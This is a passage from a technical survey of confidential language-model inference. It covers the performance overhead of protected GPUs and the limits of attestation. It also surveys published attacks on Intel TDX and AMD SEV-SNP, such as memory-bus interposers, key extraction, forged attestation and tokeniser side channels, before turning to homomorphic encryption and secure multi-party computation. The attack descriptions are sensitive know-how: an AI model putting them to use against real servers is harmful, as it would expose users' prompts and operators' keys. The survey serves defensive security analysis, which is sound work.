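Another loss came from SGLang, a widely used serving program. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In protected mode the copy forced the GPU to wait, and a small model lost 34–39% of its throughput. NVIDIA has since written a patch that moves the copying out of the way. Asad and Grunseid's other results, all on B200s, show how far the loss depends on the job:

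| Workload | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-weight model, patched software | 1 | 1.2% (median), 6.5% at worst |
| 229-billion-weight model, replies of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| the same | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| the same, replies of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| training | 8 | 10–13% |

Short replies lose more performance because prefill, when the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data, makes up a larger share of the work. Training also loses a lot of performance because the GPUs repeatedly exchange data to combine their gradients. The small figures are also imprecise. With eight GPUs and 2,048-token replies, separate series of runs gave performance losses of about 1%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

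NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-weight model on B300s. It promises 98% of unprotected performance in its headline, but only two of the 14 settings it lists lost 2% or less. Both sets of results still support the conclusion that a well-configured service usually loses a few per cent.

Hardware isolation makes loading a model much slower. In different tests by Asad and Grunseid, transfers to a protected GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At the protected speeds, 140 gigabytes of weights take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The delay won't matter to an operator who loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it might matter to one who often swaps models.

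### Loaded is not the same as run

Attestation covers only what a machine loaded at the start, so it misses later attacks such as the router manipulation mentioned earlier. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event, which keeps it from slowing down individual requests, but repeating it wouldn't detect these attacks either.

If an attacker takes over a virtual machine's serving software after a user has checked the machine, a new report will still show the same start-up hashes, because the machine did start with the right software. The log of later measurements doesn't help much either, since it contains only what software inside the machine adds to it.

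In some systems, code in the trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes each input and output and puts the hashes in the attestation report. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite PAL\*M, which does this for large generative models on protected GPUs. The hashes tie an answer to a particular machine, but the user still has to assume that the software on that machine was behaving properly at the time.

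Chantasantitam and colleagues propose EVOLVE, a system that records the execution itself. It produces a proof of execution, which is evidence that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. This is a signed record from trusted hardware rather than a proof in the strict sense, so it is only as reliable as the hardware. Before EVOLVE, researchers had built such systems mainly for microcontrollers, using hardware features that servers lack.

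EVOLVE uses a modified compiler and a small monitor. The compiler gives each model its own section of memory. It then rewrites the program so that every indirect call (a jump to an address the program computes as it runs) and nearly every write to memory go through the monitor first. The monitor is in the virtual machine's firmware, so the hashes in the attestation report cover it.

When a user requests a particular model, the monitor stores the input and allows only that model's code to write the output. If any other code tries, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation. It also records attempts to alter the input or the record itself, and indirect calls into a model that the user didn't request. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the free field of Intel's report. The flags show whether the operation started and finished, and whether the writes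 and the calls stayed within the rules. The user accepts the answer only if all four conditions hold.

The monitor's checks would catch an attack that makes a different model write the answer, but they don't establish that the answer is correct. A defective chip could get a multiplication wrong without breaking any of the monitor's rules. Writes to the weights also don't count as violations, so the weights need separate protection, such as read-only memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the monitor's policy checks match their specification, but they didn't formally verify the rest of the monitor.

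Tests of EVOLVE on Intel TDX used small classifiers, the largest of which took up 29 megabytes. Requests took on average 1.07 times as long as on TDX without EVOLVE for decision trees, and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. Each checked write takes about half a microsecond, so the slowdown depends on how much a model calculates between writes. One small network took 3.73 times as long, while the largest decision-tree model showed no measurable slowdown. EVOLVE added less than two milliseconds to each request.

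We can learn little from those ratios about a language model, because EVOLVE can't yet run one on a GPU. Its programs run directly on the firmware, without the operating system that NVIDIA's drivers need. A more basic obstacle is that the monitor detects only writes made by the CPU, and in a large model the GPU makes nearly all of them. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the extension to GPUs for future work, so for now a user of a protected language model can confirm which software the machine loaded but has to trust that this software produced the reply.

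## How has hardware isolation been broken?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly read data from protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and in several cases also changed it or forged attestation reports. Nearly all of these attacks targeted the CPU. Attacking the CPU is enough to expose a model on a protected GPU, because the prompts and weights pass through the CPU's virtual machine first. Some attacks required putting a small circuit board into the server, while others required only control of the host's software, which a cloud operator already has.

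### Reading the memory bus

An interposer between a memory module and the motherboard can record all the data that passes between them. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a version for the DDR5 memory in current servers for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their equipment records only one memory channel, so the attacker must also control the host's operating system to direct the data they want onto that channel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

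The interposer records only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so an attacker can recognise a value that repeats at the same address. This weakness exposed Intel's attestation keys. On each machine, a single Intel program holds a key that vouches for all the other attestation keys. It signs with a method called ECDSA, which uses a new secret number $k$ for every signature. The signing code processes $k$ a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches one entry from a small table it has just written to memory. Each entry looks the same when the code reads it as when the code wrote it, so an observer can tell which entry the code fetched and therefore what those bits of $k$ are. The rest is algebra. One part of the signature is

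$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n$$

where $h$ is the hash of the signed message, $r$ the other part of the signature, $d$ the private key and $n$ a public constant. Anyone who knows $k$ can solve this for $d$.

Chuang and colleagues stole the signing key from a single signing operation on a machine that had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. With that key they could sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no protection. The attack breaks both secrecy and attestation, and the attestation failure affects far more than the machine with the interposer. Intel can revoke a key it knows to be stolen, but nothing in a forged report shows that the key was stolen.

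AMD's newest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which can stop the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. It doesn't stop an attacker from reading the ciphertext on the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on these processors too.

Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail worked only on older DDR4 memory. WireTap compiled a dictionary of encrypted values, much as TEE.fail did. Battering RAM used a $50 board to make one address secretly refer to the memory behind another, which gave the attacker read and write access to memory protected by SGX. The processors check for such duplicate addresses at start-up, but the board creates them later, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel acknowledges that both methods can expose SGX attestation keys.

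### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containerised programs in Intel's protected virtual machines. They ran a notebook service and a language-model front end without hardware protection, and used forged Intel reports to make both appear protected. Both services also passed NVIDIA's attestation, because the researchers presented another computer's GPU report as their own.

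An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation report can get around the GPU's protections without breaking the GPU. The GPU's own report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is in protected mode, but not which machine it is attached to. The user relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the chip is attached to that machine, and the attacker can use a forged CPU report to replace that software.

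In a relay attack, the attacker passes on another machine's genuine evidence. A fresh random number from the user doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward the number too. Tying the report to the attested machine's own encryption key prevents it as long as that key stays secret, but several of the attacks described here extract keys from protected virtual machines.

### Making writes disappear

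TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues published in September 2026, interferes with DDR5 memory. Its interposer costs $159 in parts, takes minutes to install, and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

The board drops chosen writes to memory without alerting the processor. The old value stays in place, and the processor later decrypts it as if it were current because the encryption doesn't verify freshness. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers believe this is the first attack to tamper with data on a fully updated TDX machine, rather than only read it.

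On TDX, a dropped write can leave the attacker's old data in a table that determines which memory a virtual machine may use. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server, and De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways.

One attack switches a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy its memory in plaintext. The victim's settings are encrypted under a different key, so the attacker can only scramble them until the debug bit happens to be set. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so it takes two attempts on average. The attacker then restores the original settings, and the victim's attestation status is unchanged.

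Second, they overwrote the start-up hash of their own virtual machine with the hash of a legitimate one. The hardware then signed a valid report for a machine that could contain any backdoor. A user who checked the report would send prompts to the attacker.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode prevents the first of these results but not the second. Its tags expose data written under another virtual machine's key, but in the second case the attacker uses their own machine's key. The impact is more limited on AMD processors, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

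### Attacks by the host's software

Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP require no physical access to the server. SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records each memory page's owner and what that owner may do with it. At start-up, a security processor on the chip fills in this table over AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. The motherboard's firmware, or BIOS, configures some of that network's routes. AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model because the cloud provider controls it.

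In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a hostile BIOS can make the security processor's writes to the table disappear while the machine still reports that protection started normally. The hypervisor can then read and change any protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, so all three guarantees fail. The attack, called Fabricked, worked every time and required no code inside the victim's machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. It resembles DDRop, except that the write is lost inside the chip.

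*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes a family of attacks that began with Fabricked. It attributes the underlying flaws to a mismatch between an interconnect designed for performance and the demands of security. Staleus, a later attack in the family, makes the security processor use outdated values from memory while newer ones sit in the CPU's caches, so it defeats freshness without an interposer. The researchers used it to turn on debugging in a fully attested virtual machine, insert their own code and bias the Linux random number generator. Programs make encryption keys from random numbers, so a biased generator can weaken keys the machine creates later. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel TDX, which has no comparable security processor at the root of its protection.

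*Mior* (2026) describes another variant, in which the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls. The device returns the values the processor expects, so its checks pass while part of the table stays unset. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers call the attack software-only, but it requires a suitable device in the server, such as the graphics card they used, and an AI server usually has several graphics cards. The researchers tested one AMD Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

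*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, attacked integrity through a different part of the processor. A running program uses a value called the stack pointer to find its current working data and the place to continue after a subroutine. The hypervisor can shift this pointer inside a protected virtual machine by running code alongside it on the same processor core, so that the program continues in the wrong place or uses the wrong data. The researchers used such errors to get past password checks and run code with full privileges. They also recovered a private key from a single faulty signature, which shows that an attack on integrity can also compromise secrecy.

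AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity, with a score of 4.6, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The score is probably modest because the attacker must already have administrator access to the host. For most software, that access is hard to get, but confidential computing is meant to protect against attackers who have it, so such scores can understate the danger to its users.

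### Recovering prompts from side channels

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, the attack most specific to language models. It runs on the host and records which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, without breaking any encryption. It blocks pages of memory and waits for the virtual machine to request them, and it also observes the shared caches. The resulting trace is accurate to 64 bytes but doesn't show the memory's contents.

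Such a trace is enough to reconstruct a prompt. Before the model can process any text, a program called a tokeniser looks up each piece of it in a table. The location it reads depends on the text, and the lookup method is public, so the sequence of locations identifies the tokens that make up the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated this with the tokenisers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and studied how well the attack recovers credit card details and US social security numbers. The GPU's protection doesn't prevent this, because the leak occurs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything.

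The attack affected all three Intel server processors the researchers tested. In November 2025 they notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind, so the attack doesn't contradict any promise Intel made, but it does undermine promises that a model provider might make to users based on Intel's hardware.

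Service providers can fix the tokeniser themselves. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a version whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and it covers Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. It is slower, but running the model still takes most of the time. This protects only the tokeniser, so any other program that handles the prompt needs similar protection. A virtual machine could also watch for an unusual number of page faults, which TDXRay causes. To remove the hardware behaviour that two of TDXRay's four methods rely on, Intel would have to label cached data with the encryption key it belongs to.

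*SKYFALL* shows that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start on an AMD processor, part of the virtual machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can recover it through a side channel. The researchers used this to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had altered the machine to pause at the right moment, but they say an attacker could get the same effect by stepping through the program from outside. An attacker with such a key could read any model weights stored on the disk.

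### Leaks on the way to the GPU

Much less is publicly known about weaknesses in NVIDIA's protected mode. Gu and colleagues examined an H100 and found smaller problems than those on the CPU side. The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through shared memory that the host can read. The contents of each command are encrypted, but metadata such as its sequence number and queue position is not, so an observer can see when the driver issues commands and sometimes infer their type.

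The host can also change some of this metadata. The GPU would detect an altered command, but the host could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by moving the markers for the next item to read or write. Gu and colleagues consider this a possible partial loss of integrity.

An observer could also estimate the size of memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor from their timing. Researchers recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one virtual machine, and transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. The host could tamper with the signal that reports when the GPU has finished wiping memory, because that signal is unprotected.

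These leaks reveal activity around a computation rather than the prompts or weights. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and making the timing less informative.

### Masking a model with reused noise

Some designs don't need a protected GPU. They keep a small part of the model in a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) and run the heavy multiplications on an ordinary GPU. A typical use is to protect a proprietary model on a customer's device from the customer.

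In one such design, the owner shuffles the weights with a secret permutation, and the TEE masks the numbers it sends to the GPU. If $a$ is a list of numbers inside the model and $W$ a matrix of weights, the TEE adds random noise $m$ and the GPU computes

$$(a + m)W = aW + mW$$

The TEE then subtracts $mW$ to get the right answer. But calculating $mW$ for fresh noise takes as much work as calculating $aW$, which is the work the TEE was meant to avoid. Designers therefore prepare a few noise lists $m_1, \dots, m_K$ and their products with $W$ in advance, and use a new random mixture each time:

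$$m = \alpha_1 m_1 + \dots + \alpha_K m_K$$

The mixtures look random but can vary in only $K$ independent ways. With ten noise lists of 4,096 numbers each, at least 4,086 independent combinations of the masked numbers contain no noise. An attacker who collects enough masked data can identify these combinations.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, used this flaw to recover the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. The attack works even if the TEE itself is perfect, and they report that it scales to models with 405 billion weights.

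The same shortcut defeats an integrity check in Soter and TSQP, two systems that mix real inputs with test inputs whose answers the TEE already has, so that it may catch a GPU that returns false results. Soter makes its tests from only ten stored examples, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Fresh noise would repair both kinds of system, but Saini and colleagues find that it takes too much time and memory to be practical, so the flaw comes from trying to make these designs fast.

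### Patches and new hardware

Most of the attacks that need only host software have patches or will soon. The attacks on the memory bus have no patches, because they exploit the encryption method built into the chip. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change that method with an update.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | interposer (DDR4) | secrecy, attestation | new hardware |
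| Battering RAM | interposer (DDR4) | secrecy, integrity, attestation | new hardware; cryptographic integrity helps on newer Intel chips |
| TEE.fail | interposer (DDR5), host software | secrecy, attestation | new hardware |
| DDRop | interposer (DDR5), host software | all three on Intel TDX | new hardware; cryptographic integrity blocks part |
| Fabricked | hypervisor, BIOS | all three | firmware update |
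| Mior | hypervisor, BIOS, a device such as a GPU | all three | firmware of August 2026; further update planned for December |
| StackWarp | hypervisor | integrity, then secrecy | updates of July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | hypervisor | secrecy | update of August 2026; further update planned for November |
| TDXRay | hypervisor | secrecy | rewritten software; new hardware for a fuller fix |

The operator decides whether to install an update, so a patch helps users who distrust the operator only if their software rejects attestation reports from unpatched machines. New flaws also keep appearing in the same places. Mior and Fabricked, for example, are separate flaws, so fixing one didn't fix the other.

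### Is it reasonable to exclude physical attacks?

Intel and AMD both consider interposers outside their threat models. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel didn't assign an official vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel points out that it described these limits in 2021, and it advises users to know how the machines they rely on are physically protected.

Excluding physical attacks is sensible for a user who trusts the cloud company but worries about hackers or a rogue administrator working remotely. These attackers can't install a circuit board, and a large data centre has guards and access controls. Software attacks matter more for this user, and the hardware makers do patch those.

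Hardware isolation is much harder to defend when the adversary is the operator, who owns the building and employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. Their attack requires one brief physical visit and then runs entirely in software. They add that a technician could make that visit, someone could plant the board while the server is in transit, or a government could compel access.

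Using DDRop to spy on a large service could be hard to keep secret, because the attack needs a board in each server and the operator would have to tamper with thousands of them. This is less of an obstacle with TEE.fail, because an operator can use a key stolen from one machine to make any number of unprotected machines appear protected.

The makers also exclude different attacks. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes attackers with physical access to the host and excludes only sophisticated methods such as opening the chip's package. But the GPU's protected mode works only with an Intel or AMD processor, whose maker excludes attacks that use a $159 board. A customer who reads only the GPU's threat model could easily overestimate how well the whole system is protected.

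Some services now try to prove where their processors are by accepting attestation only from machines in known cloud data centres, or only from a list of chips that someone has confirmed to be in a secure place. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. These checks stop an anonymous participant from running a tampered server at home, but a user who distrusts the data centre's operator still needs someone else to vouch for what happens inside the building.

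## Can a model run on data that stays encrypted?

Two cryptographic methods let a server run a model without seeing the prompt. With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. With secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a random-looking piece of every number and calculate on the pieces. In both cases, someone who fully controls one server, hardware included, can't read the prompt. Both methods are far slower than ordinary inference, and in their usual forms neither lets the user check that the answer is correct.

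### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

Cryptographers first envisioned such encryption in 1978, and Craig Gentry constructed the first full scheme in 2009, according to *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026). The principle is easiest to see in a toy version of a later scheme that uses only whole numbers. The user keeps a secret key $p$, here 1,001. To encrypt a digit $m$, the user picks random numbers $r$ and $q$ and computes

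$$c = m + 10r + pq$$

To decrypt, the user divides $c$ by 1,001, takes the remainder and reads its last digit.

With $r=2$ and $q=57$, the digit 3 becomes 57,080. With $r=1$ and $q=34$, the digit 2 becomes 34,046. A server without the key can add these ciphertexts to get 91,126. The user divides by 1,001, finds a remainder of 35 and reads its last digit, 5, which is 3 + 2. The server can also multiply the ciphertexts to get 1,943,345,680. The remainder is then 276, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

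The term $10r$ is noise, and multiplication makes it grow. The two remainders started at 23 and 12, and multiplying them gave 276. If the server multiplies by the encrypted 2 again, the remainder should be 3,312, but a remainder can't exceed 1,000. The user gets 309 and reads the last digit as 9 instead of 2. A scheme like this therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

Anyone could break the toy version quickly. Real schemes use polynomials with very large coefficients, and their security depends on how hard it is to solve linear equations that contain small random errors.

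### Packing thousands of numbers together

Language models that run on encrypted data mostly use a scheme called CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works on approximate real numbers, which is accurate enough for neural networks. Each ciphertext holds a long list of numbers in positions called slots. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses 32,768 slots. A single operation adds or multiplies all the slots of two ciphertexts at once, and a rotation shifts every number by the same number of slots.

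Software has to build matrix products from these operations. For a two-by-two matrix, it can use

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = (a, d)\odot(x, y) + (b, c)\odot(y, x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies slot by slot and $(y,x)$ is the encrypted list after a rotation. Larger matrices work the same way, with one list of weights for each diagonal. The weights themselves stay in plaintext on the server, so this set-up protects the user from the provider but doesn't protect a model's owner from the company that runs the server.

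Even plaintext weights take up far more space in the form CKKS needs. Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, ordinarily takes up about 16 gigabytes. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes up 112 terabytes in CKKS form, and compresses that to 982 gigabytes.

Each multiplication in CKKS uses up one level of a fixed budget, which is 13 levels in *Cachemir*. When the budget runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext through a step called bootstrapping. The server runs the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted, using an encrypted form of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same numbers, with a restored budget and a little extra error.

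Jayashankar and colleagues measured 14.5 milliseconds for one bootstrap on one NVIDIA B200 and 7.5 milliseconds on eight. One pass of Llama-3-8B over a 128-token prompt needs 5,890 bootstraps. At 14.5 milliseconds each, they would take 85 seconds, about a third of the 241 seconds the whole pass takes on one B200. Bootstrapping takes a larger share of the time during decode. In *Cachemir*, it accounts for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds each layer needs per token.

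### Replacing softmax with polynomials

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, but a transformer needs other operations. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses exponentials and a division. Normalisation divides each list of numbers by its typical size, which requires an inverse square root. Activation functions such as SiLU, which transform the values nonlinearly between two matrix multiplications, also contain an exponential.

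Engineers replace these functions with polynomials, which consist only of additions and multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a degree that is enough to keep the error below $\tau$:

$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

Here $h$ is half the width of the input interval, and $C$ and $s$ depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the width of the interval doubles the polynomial degree needed. Higher degrees use more levels, so they tend to require more bootstrapping.

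This problem is worse in language models because a few of their internal values are much larger than the rest, and all slots share one polynomial. Fan and colleagues therefore use a mathematically equivalent version of the model that spreads large values over many positions. They measure the range of each function's input on sample text and widen it by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still push a value outside that range, where the polynomial quickly becomes inaccurate, and the server can't detect this. Jayashankar and colleagues leave robustness to unusual and adversarial inputs to future work.

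For softmax, the server first divides the scores by a power of two, so that the exponential covers only a narrow range. It then repeatedly doubles the scores again with the identity

$$\text{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\text{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(x)_j^2}$$

For example, if softmax turns two scores into proportions of 2/3 and 1/3, the squares of those proportions are 4/9 and 1/9. Dividing each square by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, which is what softmax gives for the doubled scores.

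*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces some polynomials with encrypted lookup tables, using a second encryption scheme, TFHE. TFHE handles one number at a time, so it is slow for the thousand or so exponentials in a softmax but efficient for the single division that follows. In one test, splitting the work between the two schemes this way cut the time for a softmax from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds. A single table has only 2,048 entries, which is too few to be accurate. In an earlier system that relied on such tables, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) rose by 116% on average across four models. *ROSETTA* divides the input range into segments, each with its own table, and perplexity rose by 1.4%.

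### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) keeps each number secret by splitting it into shares. Suppose a user wants two servers to add 7 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The user picks 42 at random as the first share of 7, which makes the second share 65, since 42 + 65 = 107, or 07. The user splits 5 into 81 and 24 in the same way. Each server sees one random number per secret and learns nothing from it. To add the secrets, each server adds its own shares, which gives 23 and 89. These add up to 112, which is kept as 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

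Multiplication needs preparation. Before the calculation, the servers receive shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product. They then reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$ to each other and use

$$xy = ab + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

Each server works out the first three terms with its own shares, and Server 1 also adds the last.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 42 | 65 | 7 |
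| $y$ | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| $a$ | 60 | 43 | 3 |
| $b$ | 15 | 94 | 9 |
| $ab$ | 50 | 77 | 27 |
| $x-a$, revealed | 82 | 22 | 4 |
| $y-b$, revealed | 66 | 30 | 96, or −4 |
| $xy$ | 54 | 81 | 35 |

The revealed values leak no information because $a$ and $b$ are random and the servers use them only once. But the servers must exchange messages to finish, and these exchanges determine how long a model takes to run.

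In Llama-3-8B, SiLU acts on 14,336 numbers per token in each of 32 layers, or 59 million numbers for a 128-token prompt. Just one secret multiplication per number would require each server to send two eight-byte values for each, or about 0.94 gigabytes. At 400 megabytes per second, the speed that *FuseFSS* (2026) assumes for a long-distance network, sending this takes 2.3 seconds. A GPU does the multiplications themselves in well under a millisecond. SiLU also needs many such steps in sequence, and each must wait for the previous exchange to finish.

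Matrix multiplication requires relatively little communication between the servers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, but the servers only have to reveal $2n^2$ masked numbers. Some systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and MPC for the other functions. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1.4 to 30.4 times less MPC traffic than earlier systems that combine the two methods, and runs 1.3 to 9.8 times faster.

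Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, raise another problem because the choice of weights reveals something about the token. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects the weights without revealing the choice. With this method, a model 63 times larger takes 15.2 times as long to run.

MPC can also hide the weights if the owner divides them into shares. The main assumption is that the servers don't collude. If one company controls both, it can add the shares together and read everything.

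### How slow encrypted inference is

The table lists recent homomorphic results for Llama-3-8B alongside older MPC results. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that divides the work among GPUs automatically. The MPC times for LLaMA-7B come from a list in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025), and Jayashankar and colleagues cite the BOLT time. BERT-Base is a small model that classifies text.

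| System | Job | Hardware or parties | Time | Traffic during the run | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic: You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, prefill, 128 tokens | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | prompt and result | 0.035% error in final internal values |
| the same | the same | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | prompt and result | as above |
| Homomorphic: Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, prefill, 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 43 s | prompt and result | checked on multiple-choice questions |
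| Homomorphic: *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B, one token of decode | 1 A100 | 97 s | prompt and result | no change in perplexity |
| Homomorphic: *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B, one token of decode | 1 A100 | 311 s | prompt and result | perplexity up 1.6% |
| MPC: BOLT (2024) | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | two parties, local network | 91 s | continuous exchange | – |
| MPC: PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | three servers | 200 s | continuous exchange | – |
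| MPC: BumbleBee (2023) | LLaMA-7B | two parties | 832 s | continuous exchange | – |

Jayashankar and colleagues report that one B200 finishes the same Llama-3-8B prefill in 0.02 seconds without encryption. Their encrypted version takes about 2,000 times as long on eight GPUs. Newer software from You and colleagues uses less total GPU time, taking 94.5 seconds on a single H100, roughly 3,000 times the unencrypted 0.03 seconds.

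The slowdown is greater for decode. An A100 can read 16 gigabytes of weights in about 8 milliseconds, which is close to the time it takes to generate a token without encryption, so *Cachemir* is about 12,000 times slower. A 500-token reply would take 13 hours at *Cachemir*'s reported speed and 43 hours at *ROSETTA*'s.

The two decode figures conflict. *ROSETTA* is supposed to be the faster system, but its comparison uses a reimplementation of *Cachemir* that took 8.16 minutes per token on the same type of GPU, five times the original figure. Both papers report about 4.25 hours for *Cachemir* on ordinary processors, so the discrepancy lies in the GPU measurements. Both also add up the times of separate parts rather than timing a complete run. A minute or more per token is a safe estimate, but the exact figure is uncertain.

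Jayashankar and colleagues also used homomorphic encryption to run BERT-Base in 8.8 seconds, compared with 91 seconds for BOLT, an MPC system. But they used eight B200 GPUs while BOLT ran on ordinary processors, so this doesn't establish which method is faster on equal hardware.

Several research groups have designed chips for homomorphic encryption. The fastest design in Jayashankar and colleagues' comparison would be about 4.4 times as fast as their eight B200 GPUs on smaller jobs, but the figures for these chips come from simulations rather than finished chips. The designs also can't run Llama-3-8B, because it exceeds their memory and they can't fetch data from the host during a computation. The GPU times in the table are therefore a firmer guide to what is possible.

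The user's device also has to send the server a set of evaluation keys, which let the server rotate and multiply ciphertexts and typically take up 10 to 50 gigabytes. Uploading them at 100 megabits per second takes from 13 minutes to over an hour, but only has to be done once. In Fan and colleagues' system, the device also converts the text to tokens and looks up each token's list of numbers. This avoids the tokeniser leak that TDXRay exploited, but the user needs a copy of the part of the model that contains these lists, which is about one gigabyte for Llama-3-8B. The server still learns the length of the prompt.

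These delays rule the method out for chatbots. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using it for jobs that can wait, such as a hospital screening genetic data with another company's model.

### Checking an encrypted answer

Encryption that lets a server calculate on data also lets it tamper with the result. In the toy scheme, a server that adds 1 to the ciphertext 91,126 changes the user's answer from 5 to 6, and the altered ciphertext is as valid as the original. The same weakness would let a provider substitute a cheaper model. *Cachemir*, *ROSETTA*, Fan and colleagues, and Jayashankar and colleagues all assume that the server may try to learn the user's data but follows the protocol. A server that follows the protocol can still miscalculate, and *When and Where Faults Matter* (2026) studies hardware errors during CKKS multiplication.

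According to *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026), a malicious server can in some deployments recover the user's key by altering ciphertexts. CKKS has a related weakness that exists even when the server computes honestly. A ciphertext consists of two parts, $a$ and $b$, and decryption computes $b + as$, where $s$ is the secret key. The server already has $a$ and $b$, so if the user shares the exact decrypted numbers, the server can solve for $s$. The remedy, called noise flooding, is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it.

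The server can make its result verifiable by attaching a succinct proof that it performed the right operations on the ciphertexts. Such proofs take a lot of computation because proof systems and CKKS use different kinds of arithmetic. In 2025, Cascudo and colleagues published a framework that reduced this mismatch, but they estimated its overhead only for a single CKKS multiplication followed by noise flooding. Fan and colleagues tested an arrangement of Llama-3-8B with 425,984 encoded blocks of weights in each layer, so a pass through all 32 layers takes at least 13 million multiplications. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* aims to reach realistic applications for the first time. Nobody appears to have published the overhead of a proof for a whole encrypted language model.

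Checks that need less computation rely on the secrecy of the encrypted data, for example by hiding test values in it so that the server can't tell which values the user will check. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) warns that such approaches tend to be secure only against weak attackers.

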